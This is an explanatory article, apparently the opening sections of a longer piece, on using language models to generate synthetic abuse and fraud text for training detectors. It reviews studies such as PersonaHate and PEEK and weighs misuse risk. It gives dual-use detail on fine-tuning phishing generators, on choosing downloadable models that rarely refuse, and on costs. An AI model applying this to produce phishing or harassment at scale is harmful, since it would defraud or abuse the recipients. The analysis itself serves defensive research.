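# Text generators built to train abuse and fraud detectors: misuse risk and defensive value

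## What is an augmentation generator, and why build one?

Social networks, email services and phone companies use detectors to separate harmful messages from harmless ones. A detector is a classifier trained on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless. Good examples of abuse and fraud are hard to get, so researchers use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to write artificial ones. An augmentation generator is a language model, together with its prompts or added training, that writes these examples. Its builders want its output to be as close as possible to real abuse or fraud, which is also why people worry about it.

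### How a detector learns

From here on, adverts for garden gnomes will stand in for abuse and fraud, because the method is the same and they are more pleasant to read about. Suppose a gardening club has a busy message board. Members post about seeds, slugs and watering the greenhouse, and a trader occasionally posts a gnome advert. The club wants a program to hold the adverts back.

Volunteers mark each of the old posts "advert" or "ordinary". A training program then feeds the posts to the detector, which turns each into numbers, multiplies them by weights and produces a score. When an advert scores low or an ordinary post scores high, the program changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and it repeats this many thousands of times. The club then picks a threshold, and the detector flags every new post that scores above it.

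The adverts are the positive class, meaning the messages the detector is meant to find. Having very few of them is a problem. If the club has only three adverts on file and all three contain the words "half price", the detector may put most of its weight on that phrase. It will then miss an advert that offers two gnomes for one, and flag the treasurer's note about half-price compost. Statisticians call this overfitting, because the detector has fitted accidental features of its examples. *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review* (Vidgen and Derczynski, 2020) covers 63 public datasets for training abuse detectors, and warns of overfitting with those that contain little abuse, because they lack variety in how people word it.

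### Counting the mistakes

Suppose 10,000 messages arrive and 100 of them are harmful. The base rate, the share of all messages that are harmful, is 1%. The detector catches 80 of the harmful messages and raises 198 false alarms.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Recall is the share of harmful messages that the detector catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are harmful, here 80 out of 278, or about 29%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 42.3 on a scale of 0 to 100. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower figure than the ordinary average of about 54, so high recall alone doesn't give a detector a good F1.

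Accuracy would be a useless measure here because a program that never flagged anything would classify 99% of the messages correctly, compared with 97.8% for this detector.

The detector's precision is poor even though it wrongly flags only 2% of harmless messages, because there are 99 harmless messages for every harmful one. Precision depends on that ratio. In the datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, 36.7% of the content was abusive on average, while they estimate that the figure outside such datasets is probably under 1%. On 10,000 messages with the datasets' mix, the same detector would catch 2,936 of 3,670 harmful ones and raise about 127 false alarms, for a precision of 96%.

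This is a practical problem for anyone reading published scores. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested public hate speech detectors on a random sample of one day's tweets. Average precision, which summarises precision over all levels of recall, was 9.4% on the real sample, against 40% on academic datasets and 87.2% on purpose-built test cases. The base rate explains only part of the gap. The detectors also confused hate with ordinary rudeness, which is far more common, and academic datasets often concentrated on different groups from those that people on Twitter were attacking.

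A precision figure alone can mislead in the other direction. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts enforcement precision on Facebook at around 91% at the end of June 2026. This figure measures how often Meta was right when it acted, but doesn't show how much it missed.

### Why harmful examples are scarce

Collecting examples takes a lot of reading because the base rate is low. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labelled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022. An estimated 0.29% were hateful and 0.025% violently hateful. At those rates, someone reading tweets at random would have to read about 345,000 to find 1,000 hateful ones, and four million to find 1,000 violently hateful ones. The *HateDay* sample, drawn from the same day, gave a rate of 0.7% under a wider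 definition that includes attacks on political groups.

The 2026 estimate still works out at roughly 225,000 hateful original tweets a day across eight languages, so hate is not rare in absolute terms. But researchers lack hateful text that somebody has found, labelled and released.

The usual shortcut is to search for it, by keyword or in communities with a bad reputation, which is how datasets end up more than a third abusive. The shortcut has costs. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an analysis of one widely used collection in which two people had written 70% of the sexist tweets and a single person 99% of the racist ones. A detector trained on that may learn to recognise three authors. (The gardening club would have the same problem if all its adverts came from one trader with a fondness for exclamation marks.)

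Examples of fraud often never reach anyone who could use them. The FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), testimony to Congress by the US consumer protection agency, cites research in which only 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. Consumers reported just over $12 billion in fraud losses for 2024, but the agency thinks the true cost could be as high as $195.9 billion after allowing for under-reporting. In Britain, the ONS's *Crime in England and Wales* (2026), a bulletin from the national statistics office, warns that recorded fraud is a poor guide to the real volume because many victims do not report it. The office relies instead on a household survey, which found about 4.5 million incidents in a year but does not supply the text of the messages.

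Privacy also limits the data available for training. Platforms hold large stores of content that their moderators have removed, but they seldom share it. Vidgen and Derczynski quote earlier researchers who attribute this to privacy, ethics and public relations. Text messages raise a greater privacy problem, because checking them by hand means reading people's private correspondence.

People also have to read the abusive text. Professional moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds for a decision and may make thousands in a shift, according to *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, with hate speech, violence and sexual abuse mixed in among the spam. *Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research* (2022) treats exposure as unavoidable for the annotators who label such data, though employers can limit it and offer support.

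A new type of scam or a new slur raises all these problems at once, and there may be almost nothing to train on. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) calls this the cold start problem, in which a detector needs labelled examples before it can catch anything, but hand-labelling is too slow to keep up.

### From swapped words to written messages

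Augmentation means enlarging a training set with artificial examples made from real ones or modelled on them. Say the club has this advert on file: "Lovely gnomes for sale, half price this week only."

The oldest methods edit the words. Synonym replacement swaps a word for a near equivalent, giving "Charming gnomes for sale, half price this week only." Word insertion adds a word. A random insertion might yield "Lovely gnomes for Tuesday sale", while a better version inserts a blank and uses a small language model to fill it, perhaps giving "Lovely ceramic gnomes for sale". *Easy Data Augmentation*, a standard recipe that *Transplant Then Regenerate* (2025) uses as a baseline, combines replacement and insertion with random swaps and deletions. Back-translation translates the whole sentence into another language and back, and might return "Beautiful gnomes on sale, only this week at half the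 price."

These edits are easy to make, but Welsh and Edwards (2023), in *Text Generation for Dataset Augmentation in Security Classification Tasks*, point out that such methods tend either to change very little or to change the sample so much that it no longer belongs to its class. Replacing "gnomes" with "dwarfs" changes what the advert is selling. If "gnomes" stays, every version still advertises a half-price sale that ends this week, so a detector that relies on "half price" will continue to do so.

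A generator can write a message that nobody has sent. There are two common ways to set one up. With fine-tuning, the builder trains an existing language model further on the club's few dozen adverts until it produces similar text. With prompting, the builder leaves the model as it is, shows it a few adverts and asks for more. Either method might produce "Clearing out the shed! Six painted gnomes, buy one and get one free until Sunday." This message shares one word with the original, and any member of the club would recognize it as an advert.

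Welsh and Edwards trace the field's development. An early system called CBERT blanked out words in real examples and filled the gaps. Anaby-Tavor and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2, an OpenAI model, to write whole examples. They generated ten times as many examples as they started with and discarded those their classifier labeled with low confidence. Later variants differ mainly in what the model starts from. GPT3Mix blends several real examples into a new one, AugGPT rewords them one at a time, and LLM2LLM focuses on those the detector misclassified.

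The builder has to filter the raw output before training on it. A model asked for gnome adverts may also produce "Does anyone know how to get moss off a gnome?", which is fluent and on topic but not an advert. Kumar and colleagues found that GPT-2 wrote coherent text that often didn't fit the intended class. Models also sometimes refuse the request. The builder deletes refusals and duplicates, often has a second model score the rest, and must judge how strict to be. *Filtering with Confidence* (2025) describes experiments in which keeping only the safest examples was not the best policy, because some harder ones helped as long as they stayed consistent.

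People, other models, or both label the remaining generated texts. The builder then adds them to the real examples in the training set and retrains the detector.

*PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows the scale this can reach. It used eight language models to write about 34 identity groups in the voices of 2,285 invented speakers, chosen to be as different from one another as possible. Removing refusals and having several judges assess the rest produced 791,000 labelled samples. The researchers kept only 67,000 for training, balanced across the groups so that the detector would not learn far more about attacks on one religion than on another.

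Too many artificial examples can make a detector worse, though. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, gave a model between one and ten real spam emails and had it write more. Their detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity while it processes the email. Doubling the number of spam examples with artificial emails helped the best probes about as much as doubling it with real ones. Performance got worse at ten or twenty times the original number, apparently because the probes had begun to learn the generator's style, and some of the artificial emails were near copies of each other. On that evidence, a club with five real adverts should add only a handful of artificial ones, well short of a hundred.

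Generation does not spare people the unpleasant reading either. Kath and colleagues conclude that human checking is still essential, because models mislabel subtle cases and skew the data towards text they do not refuse to write. *When Testing AI Tests Us* compares content moderators with red-teamers, who coax harmful text out of models to test them, and finds that both jobs involve repeated exposure to harmful material.

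### The question of misuse

Welsh and Edwards, at the University of Bristol, built generators for offensive tweets, fake hotel reviews and spam texts, and found that the output generally improved detectors. They also wrote that their offensive-tweet generator could cheaply produce large volumes of abuse that human annotators would struggle to identify as machine-generated. Fine-tuning the model and generating the text cost them about two or three dollars per dataset. The claim about annotators is their judgement, since their experiments measured detector performance and did not test human readers.

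Welsh and Edwards thought fraud was the more dangerous case. Someone could tune a generator for social engineering (deceiving a person into giving away information, access or money) or for mass-market fraud, in which scammers contact very many people and expect a few to pay. Such a generator would make "compelling hooks cheaply available at any time" to criminals with no skill at fraud and perhaps no command of the victim's language. Welsh and Edwards had not built one, but the generator they described was a small step from what they had built.

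Welsh and Edwards answered in 2023 that the matter rested, for the moment, with OpenAI. The company ran GPT-3 on its own machines, controlled who could use it and monitored accounts for misuse. They had explained their project to OpenAI in advance to forestall any concerns. They also called for urgent work on defences, because they expected capable generators to spread.

Capable models now come with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters and run or fine-tune them privately. Zhang and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3.1 when they trained a detector. No company sees what such a copy generates or can close the account of the person running it.

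## How much does generated text improve a detector?

Generated text helps most when a detector has very few real examples to learn from, and it helps less as real examples are added. Most of the evidence concerns hate speech, and few studies test fraud detectors. In several studies, generated text did no better than much simpler methods, or did worse than the human-written text it replaced.

### Early results on hate speech

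*Towards Hate Speech Detection at Large via Deep Generative Modeling* (Wullach, Adler and Minkov, 2020) reports an early large test. The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-2 on the hateful and harmless posts in each of five public collections, making ten models. Each model wrote 600,000 short texts, and the researchers kept the 100,000 that a classifier rated best. They then trained a detector on each collection, with and without the matching 200,000 generated texts, and tested it on held-out real posts.

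With all five collections pooled, recall rose from 43.3% to 64.2% and precision fell from 89.5% to 71.8%, which raised F1 from 58.4 to 67.8. The gain was far smaller where the detector was already good, with F1 rising from 95.2 to 96.6 on the easiest collection.

The researchers also trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another, which is closer to what happens when a detector is used in a new community. Over ten such pairings, average F1 rose from 16.8 to 47.0. Nearly all of this gain came from recall, which rose from 15.1% to 42.9%. So the original detectors missed about 85% of the hate in an unfamiliar collection, and the improved ones still missed more than half.

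These test sets contain far more hate than a real platform does, and that matters here because the extra recall came with extra false alarms. The reported scores imply that about 16% of the pooled test posts were hateful, and that the share of harmless posts the detector wrongly flagged rose from roughly 0.9% to 4.6%. Applying those rates to 10,000 messages with a base rate of 1% gives this:

| | Without generated text | With generated text |
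|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages caught, out of 100 | 43 | 64 |
| False alarms, out of 9,900 | about 93 | about 460 |
| Precision | 32% | 12% |
| F1 | 37 | 21 |

The change that raised F1 by nine points in the test would lower it by about sixteen on this stream of messages. An operator could raise the threshold to remove some false alarms, but would lose some of the extra catches. Wullach and colleagues argue that recall should still come first, since people can review flagged posts but can't search for all the ones a detector missed. That is reasonable for a platform with plenty of reviewers, but might not be for a small club with one volunteer.

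A year later, *Fight Fire with Fire* (Wullach, Adler and Minkov, 2021) repeated the experiment with stronger detectors, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. These language models were first trained on large amounts of ordinary text, then on hate speech. The paper also tested the alternative of adding real posts that others had labelled. The table gives the average relative change in F1 over five collections.

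| Added to the training set | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-labelled posts from the other four collections | +7.0% | +5.2% | −0.7% |
| 10,000 generated texts | +8.1% | +7.0% | +1.1% |
| 240,000 generated texts | +10.1% | +13.2% | +3.1% |

The borrowed posts numbered about 80,000 in most cases, so 10,000 generated texts modelled on the target collection did better on average than several times as many real posts from other collections. The first 10,000 generated texts gave BERT most of its total gain, RoBERTa about half and ALBERT about a third. Wullach and colleagues attributed the improvement mainly to vocabulary, since the generated texts contained hateful terms that were missing from the originals and repeated others that had appeared only a few times. They did not expect this to help much with sarcasm or implied hate.

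### What happens when real examples run short

All five of those collections had at least a thousand hateful posts. Builders of fraud detectors often have far fewer positive examples, and Welsh and Edwards designed their 2023 experiments around that shortage. They took three existing detectors, for offensive tweets, fake hotel reviews and SMS spam, and removed real positives from the training data until between 1% and 40% remained. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on what was left and used it to write replacements until the training set was back to its original size. They compared the result with no augmentation and with three kinds of word edit, always testing on real examples that had not been used to train GPT-3 or the detector.

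The gain was largest for the reviews. The table's comparison is conservative because it sets the worst of the three GPT-3 versions against the best of everything else.

| Fake reviews kept | F1 with generated text (worst version) | F1 with the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75.7 | 73.0 |
| 3% | 77.9 | 73.4 |
| 5% | 85.1 | 73.8 |
| 10% | 87.0 | 75.7 |
| 25% | 89.6 | 84.5 |
| 40% | 90.3 | 88.3 |

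The gap peaks at just over 11 points, when 5% to 10% of the fake reviews (about 40 to 80) are left. It is small at the bottom of the range because eight reviews give GPT-3 very little to imitate. It shrinks again at the top because the detector has enough real reviews to work well without generated ones.

The results for tweets were less encouraging. The detector was built on BERT, and its F1 stayed close to the full-data score of 80.6 even after the researchers removed 60% of the offensive tweets without replacing them. Adding generated text made a negligible difference while at least a quarter of the real tweets remained, and a clear difference only when less than 10% did. Welsh and Edwards suspect that a detector built on a language model already contains much of the information that generated text could add. This caveat has become more important since 2023, because most newer detectors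 contain a language model.

On SMS spam, the generated sets gave the best results when 3% to 10% of the spam was left, or 22 to 75 messages. Once 36% was left, every method did equally well. Averaged over all the levels, a detector with no augmentation trailed the best result by 2.4%. The researchers cut that gap to 1.1% without generating any text by deleting harmless messages in the same proportion as the spam, so that the detector saw the usual mix. Part of the gap therefore came from the excess of harmless messages rather than the shortage of spam.

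Fine-tuning was essential at the time. When Welsh and Edwards prompted GPT-3 for examples without fine-tuning it, the detector trained on them did worse than random guessing. Newer models can produce usable examples from prompting alone, which is how the largest recent project generates its text.

### PersonaHate

Zhang and colleagues published PersonaHate in November 2026. Its three-stage pipeline begins with descriptions of imaginary speakers. A language model inferred about 306,000 of them from hateful posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The researchers removed near duplicates and added 200,000 general-purpose descriptions from an existing collection. A selection program then picked 2,285, each time choosing the description least like any it had already picked.

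In the generating stage, the eight language models wrote short favourable and unfavourable statements in each speaker's voice about each of the 34 identity groups. About 1.24 million requests produced 791,283 usable texts.

In the last stage, six automated judges, a mixture of general language models and dedicated moderation tools, classified every text. A text was labelled hateful if at least four judges classified it that way, which yielded 109,788 hateful texts, or 13.9% of the total. The researchers then drew up to 1,000 hateful texts for each group and matched them with as many harmless ones, for a training set of 67,452 texts.

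They tested detectors on four outside benchmarks. Three of these, HateXplain, Davidson and Measuring Hate Speech, consist of posts that people wrote on social media. The fourth, HateBenchSet, consists of text that language models wrote. Splitting the results along that line changes how they look. (The paper's prose and tables disagree in places, and the figures here come from the tables.)

| Detector | Average F1, before and after | Change on machine-written text | Average change on human-written text |
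|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify-BERT | 71.1 → 75.4 | +11.4 | +2.0 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 71.4 → 74.2 | +9.0 | +0.7 |
| LFTW-RoBERTa | 75.2 → 77.3 | +8.4 | 0.0 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 78.5 → 79.0 | +4.4 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 → 78.4 | +7.5 | +7.7 |

The top four detectors had already been trained on existing hate speech or toxicity datasets. PersonaHate raised their averages by 0.5 to 4.3 points, but most of the gain came from the machine-written benchmark. On posts written by people, two of them barely changed or got slightly worse. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had already been trained on 13 hate speech datasets, fell from 90.8 to 84.6 on Davidson. Better detection of machine-written hate is useful if abusers use language models too, but most people would take the averages to mean better detection of hate written by people.

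Llama-3.1-8B is a general-purpose model that had only a written instruction to work from before this training. It improved by about the same amount on both kinds of text, which is the best evidence in the paper that generated examples can teach a model something about real hate. But the comparison is between PersonaHate and no training at all, so it doesn't show whether an equal number of human-labelled posts would have helped Llama just as much. The large gains on very small models have the same limitation. Qwen-2.5-0.5B went from 9.1 to 67.4, but at 9.1 it was catching almost nothing, so a good part of the gain came from learning to do the task at all.

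The researchers chose the four-vote rule because it worked best on HateXplain, then used HateXplain as one of their benchmarks. This also leaks a little information from the tests into the training data, but I doubt it affected the results much, since the rule has only a handful of possible settings.

The most useful result may be the improvement on new topics. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 examples about six subjects that older datasets lack, including vaccines, masks, the Capitol riot and the war between Russia and Ukraine. After training with these examples, Llama-3.1-8B's score on a benchmark of posts about those subjects rose from 61.0 to 76.7, and Cardiff-RoBERTa's rose from 61.1 to 72.7. The best model without this training, the commercial GPT-4o-mini, scored 69.8.

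This is the cold start problem from the previous section, and 540 generated examples are a low-effort way to address it. These topics were new to the old datasets, but the generators came out years after the events and had presumably been trained on plenty of text about them. A newly invented slur would be a harder test, because it would be missing from the generator's training data too.

### What does a larger model leave for augmentation to do?

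The highest average in the main comparison belongs to Llama-3.1-70B, at 81.1. It is a larger relative of the model that PersonaHate improved to 78.4, and it had no added training. The researchers simply asked it whether each post was hateful. Someone who can afford to run it on every message has little reason to generate a training set, at least for the familiar kinds of hate in these benchmarks. (It does not appear in the comparison on new topics.)

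Most platforms can't afford that. The best small detector that Zhang and colleagues trained from scratch on PersonaHate, a version of DeBERTa-v3, is several hundred times smaller. It scored 77.5 on average and read 520 texts a second on a single graphics processor, about 11 times as fast as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 96 times as fast as the commercial Claude Opus 4.6. It nearly matched Llama-3.1-70B on the machine-written benchmark, at 88.9 against 89.1, but was again weaker on posts by people, averaging 73.7 against 78.4 on the other three benchmarks.

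So augmentation here largely transfers a large model's judgement to a small one. Welsh and Edwards recommended this in 2023, arguing that buying a little GPT-3 output to train a lightweight detector made more sense than running GPT-3 as the detector. In PersonaHate, large models write most of the examples and also help to label them. It would be surprising if a detector trained on that data did much better than the large models themselves. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six judges, averages 79.7 on its own.

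A builder who needs only a large model's judgement of what counts as abuse can have the model label real messages instead of generating abusive ones. Kath and colleagues describe a media bias project in which three language models produced 48,330 labels by majority vote. Classifiers trained on those labels matched ones trained on human labels, and on several measures beat the models that did the labelling. Where a platform has many unlabelled posts, this method removes much of the reason to build a generator. It doesn't help a builder who has no real messages to label, as is usual with a new scam.

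### Cheaper tricks that work about as well

A fair test of a generator compares it with the best simpler alternative, and Casula and Tonelli (2024) tested several in *A Target-Aware Analysis of Data Augmentation for Hate Speech Detection*. In 2023, they had found that repeating the existing examples sometimes worked as well as generating new ones. In the later study, they started from 1,000 real posts and added about 30,000 examples, using four small open-weight generators in sixteen configurations. The scores below are averages over five runs. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

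| Training data | Macro-F1 | F1 on hateful posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 real posts | 77.3 | 65.2 |
| The same posts, repeated | 77.3 | 65.3 |
| Real posts plus word edits | 79.9 | 71.4 |
| Real posts plus generated text (best result) | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| Real posts plus word edits and generated text (best result) | 80.5 | 72.2 |

The word edits, which came from Easy Data Augmentation, take almost no computing power and matched or beat every generator overall. Combining word edits with generated text did best, but by less than a point, and that score is the best of about eight attempts for each family of generators. Casula and Tonelli suggest that the methods complement each other because word edits teach a detector to ignore small changes, while generated text widens its vocabulary. Gains for particular groups were larger than the averages show. On posts about religion, F1 rose from 48.5 with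 the real posts alone to 60.1 with word edits and 62.8 with the best mixture.

This is hard to reconcile with Welsh and Edwards's experiment on tweets, where word edits made the detector worse in almost every case. One possible reason is that they edited the same few examples many times to make up for a large shortage, and they themselves suspected they had overdone it. But Casula and Tonelli also multiplied their posts thirtyfold, so I don't think anyone has a full explanation. The generators in the 2024 study were weak by current standards, with about a billion parameters each, and a modern one might beat the word edits by a clear margin. Testing that would require comparing the two directly, and the PersonaHate comparisons do not include word edits.

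In the same study, two annotators read 1,120 of the generated texts and judged whether a person could plausibly have written them. One configuration produced the best of the detectors trained on generated text alone, and the annotators judged none of its texts realistic. Unrealistic text can therefore still be useful for training a detector, and a builder might get a good part of the benefit from text that would be useless to a harasser.

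### Generated text in place of real text

Some researchers have asked a harder question, which is whether generated text can replace real examples altogether. The answers are mostly no.

In *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025) trained models to rewrite rude sentences politely, a task called detoxification. The models learned from pairs of rude and polite sentences, and for some of them, language models wrote the rude half. A model trained on human-written pairs got a joint score of 0.481 for politeness, fluency and faithfulness to the original meaning. Models trained on generated insults scored 0.428 to 0.459 when the polite half came from the same collection, and 0.322 to 0.362 when it came from negative film reviews.

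The paper attributes the poor scores to the generated text's narrow vocabulary. The human-written data contained 390 different insults, and the generated sets contained between 293 and 386. One model used a single swear word over 15,000 times, more than twice as often as the most common one in the human data. But this repetition does not explain the scores very well. Among the sets built from the original collection, the one with the fewest distinct insults gave one of the better results, while one of the film review sets had almost as many as the human data and still scored only 0.338. The bigger problem with the reviews seems to be that adding insults to an already negative sentence changed its meaning. Also, the experiment tested rewriting, which is a more delicate task than flagging.

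In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) tested detectors trained on generated text. Steering means adding a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity as it writes, to push the text towards some quality. They used it to produce examples of four kinds of bad output, including toxic text, and replaced the real examples in a detector's training set with these. Only 41 of 136 steered versions gave a better detector than ordinary prompting did, and none of the 41 was for toxicity. Because the generated text replaced real text, the experiment measures how closely it can match real text as training data, but doesn't measure the gain from adding generated examples to real ones.

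Stronger steering made the output match the target more closely and, in most cases, made it more repetitive. For two of the four qualities, the versions that matched the target best tended to produce worse detectors. Selecting examples by how well each one fits the class can therefore produce a worse detector, because a detector learns less from examples that fit well but resemble each other than from the same number of more varied examples that fit less well.

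Research on cyberbullying gives more support for replacing authentic data with generated data. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, September 2026) reports that in the team's 2025 study, detectors trained on generated conversations performed almost as well as those trained on authentic ones. The 2026 paper examines the conversations themselves. The generated ones broadly reproduced who takes part and who has power over whom, but got the amounts wrong. GPT-4o understated the abuse, Grok-2 exaggerated it, and Llama-3.3 came closest overall but made the roles less distinct.

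The limitations of generated conversations may not matter for a detector that only has to spot an insult, but they probably matter for one that has to detect a group turning on somebody over twenty messages. The authentic conversations are also limited, because they come from teenagers acting out assigned roles in set scenarios. Nobody has compared either kind with real bullying, at least in this line of work, because privacy and the age of the people involved make such records very hard to get.

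### Why generated examples fall short

Low diversity in the generated text hurts detectors most in these studies. *ToxiLab* (2024), a comparison of open-weight generators, reports that prompted models produced repetitive, blunt text with little of the subtler abuse that is hard to detect. Fine-tuning the generator on hate speech alone lowered the scores of detectors trained on its output from 60.8 to between 54.0 and 59.0. Fine-tuning it on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual content raised the score to 67.2.

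Zhang and colleagues measured the value of variety more directly, by holding the number of examples fixed. With 10,000 texts about five groups, their detector averaged 72.4 when one generator produced all the texts and 76.4 when eight did. Training on 2,000 texts from all eight generators, covering all 34 groups, gave 72.6, about the same as the single-generator set five times as large. Training on the full 67,452 texts raised the score to only 77.6. Kath and colleagues likewise found that, in financial text, each further batch of GPT-4 examples added less than the one before.

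Detectors can also learn to recognise the generator. Suppose the gardening club's generator opens most of its gnome adverts with "Clearing out the shed!" The detector will learn that phrase and flag a member who is clearing out a shed and asks for advice. It will still score well on other adverts from the same generator, so a test on generated text can overstate how well the detector works on real posts.

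Using several generators reduces this risk but can introduce a subtler version of it. In the PersonaHate corpus, the three commercial models wrote about 23% of the harmless texts but only about 5% of the hateful ones, because the judges rated so little of their output as hateful. A detector could learn to treat any text in the style of a commercial chatbot as probably harmless. The researchers balanced the training set by identity group, but this does not remove that pattern. Balancing it by generator as well would be an easy way to check whether the detector relies on this shortcut.

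Generated examples can also carry the wrong label, because a generator does not always produce what the builder asked for. Wullach and colleagues read a sample of their million generated texts and judged only 65% of the supposedly hateful ones to be hateful, even though these had already passed a filter. They judged 86% of the supposedly harmless ones to be harmless. On those figures, about a third of the hateful examples were mislabelled. The detector improved despite these errors, but they would help explain why its precision fell.

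Filtering helps, but the filter usually learned from the same small set of real examples as the generator, so it tends to keep text that resembles those examples and reject the unfamiliar cases that would have been most useful. PersonaHate's six judges avoid this problem because they don't depend on a small starting set. Their labels agreed with the majority of three human readers on 87% of a sample of 400 texts. However, they tend to label too much text as hateful. When the researchers applied the four-vote rule to HateXplain's human-labelled posts, about a quarter of the posts it marked as hateful were harmless according to the human labels.

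Some of this error cannot be removed, because people also disagree about what counts as hate. The human readers of PersonaHate agreed with each other only moderately, and the benchmarks define hate in different ways. This may be why bigger or newer models do not always do better in these tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of any model on HateXplain, at 87.5, but had one of the lowest scores on Measuring Hate Speech, at 48.0.

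### Phishing and scams

Generated examples are most needed for fraud, because victims report so little of it, but evidence on how much they help is also scarcest there. To measure the benefit, researchers need to train the same detector with and without generated text, then test both versions on real fraudulent messages. Few studies do this for phishing or scams.

The nearest results concern spam. Welsh and Edwards tested on real SMS messages and found the modest gain described above. Tyagi and Heimersheim's result with a handful of real spam emails, described in the previous section, also suggests a gain. Both results are encouraging for a builder with very little data. But spam includes a lot of ordinary advertising, and a filter that catches offers of cheap ringtones may not catch a message that appears to come from the recipient's bank.

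The fake hotel reviews, which produced the 11-point gain, are even less like real fraud. People paid through Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, wrote them, while the truthful reviews came from travel sites. A detector could do well on that test by telling paid writers from hotel guests. None of the writers was trying to get past a detector, whereas a fraudster who notices that messages are being blocked will change the wording.

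## How could a defensive generator be turned to harassment or fraud?

Someone could misuse four parts of an augmentation generator: the texts it has written, the prompts and seed material behind them, the fine-tuned model, and the filtering loop that keeps the best outputs. Each would save some work, but someone with an open-weight general-purpose model can already build substitutes for most of them in a few days. None of them provides an account to send from or the means to collect money that fraud also requires, so text comes closer to being enough for harassment than for fraud.

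### The reusable parts

The finished texts are the easiest part to replace. Zhang and colleagues' figures for each model show that three commercial models wrote about 6,000 of PersonaHate's hateful texts for roughly $120 in fees. Five models that anyone can download wrote the other 104,000 or so in about 40 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. Sorting the hateful texts from the harmless ones took about 80 hours more. A harasser who obtained the whole collection would therefore save about five days of machine time. They would still have to adapt the texts to a particular target, because the texts are statements about groups of people in the voices of imaginary speakers.

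Prompts save a misuser trial and error, though how much depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues sent identical requests to all eight generators. One downloadable model gave a usable answer 99.2% of the time, compared with 12.3% for one of the commercial models. A misuser can therefore pick a model that rarely refuses.

Seed material is harder to replace because it comes from real abuse or fraud. In PersonaHate, speaker descriptions inferred from hateful 4chan posts led one generator to write hateful text about three times as often as general-purpose descriptions did. (Both rates are well above the overall rate the paper gives for the same generator, so only the direction of the difference deserves much weight.) But those posts came from a public archive, so a misuser could get them directly.

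Real examples of fraud are scarcer than generated ones, and publishing them reveals more. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which released a public collection of real phishing websites, acknowledges that criminals could study the collection to improve their tactics, but argues that openness helps the community more than secrecy does. Private collections carry a different risk. *PEEK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points out that companies don't share the phishing emails reported to them because the emails could expose users' private information. A leak of such emails could give a fraudster the names and addresses of real people, which generated text would not provide.

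In 2023, prompting alone didn't work, so the fine-tuned model was the valuable part of a defensive generator. Even then it was cheap to replace. When Welsh and Edwards worked from less than a tenth of the real examples, the cost could be under ten cents per dataset. With newer models, the main benefit of fine-tuning is that the user discards less of the generated text.

PEEK is a phishing generator built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on real phishing emails alongside a second program trained to distinguish its output from those emails, and each improved in response to the other. They then had ChatGPT check the output and kept only what it classified as phishing. They report that their method raised the share of usable emails from 21.4% to 84.8%. At the lower rate, a fraudster would need about 4,700 drafts to get 1,000 usable emails, and at the higher rate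 about 1,200. That is a real advantage for a fraudster who sends everything unread, but one willing to discard bad drafts could run a worse generator for four times as long. The researchers planned to publish both the emails and the models once the paper was accepted.

In *SoK*, much the same team (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later reviewed 56 studies of phishing written with language models. They rated the difficulty of adapting a model at 4 or 5 out of 5, and that of simply asking for a phishing email at 1. Downloading a ready-made phishing model would therefore spare a criminal one of the hardest methods, but the easiest method, asking for the email, already works with models that don't refuse.

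The filtering loop is ordinary software. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes a free general-purpose toolkit for making artificial data. It starts from seed examples, varies them, has language models write drafts, and scores the drafts with fixed rules and other models. The user checks a small batch, adjusts the settings and then runs the process at full scale. People use it for jobs such as writing database queries, and it would work much the same way for adverts. The part specific to abuse detection is the scorer, and a phisher would have little reason to want one that picks out recognisable phishing.

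### What text supplies and what it doesn't

Suppose a dishonest trader gets hold of the gardening club's generator and produces a thousand gnome adverts within a day. To defraud anyone, the trader still needs an account on the message board, members who want a gnome, and a way to receive their money. What someone needs besides the generated text differs between harassment and the two main kinds of fraud.

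| Misuse | What text supplies | What the misuser still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | The abuse itself | A target, accounts, and a way to keep posting after moderators step in |
| Targeted social engineering | A believable story and replies to questions | Facts about the target, a believable sender, and a use for whatever the target gives away |
| Mass-market fraud | An opening message in any language, and replies to those who answer | Addresses, bulk delivery, and a way to collect money |

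Research on generated phishing mostly concerns writing the messages. In their review, Chen and colleagues deliberately leave out registering web domains, delivering the messages and harvesting passwords. A study can therefore show that a model writes excellent phishing emails without showing that anyone could run a phishing campaign with it.

### Harassment and GPT-4chan

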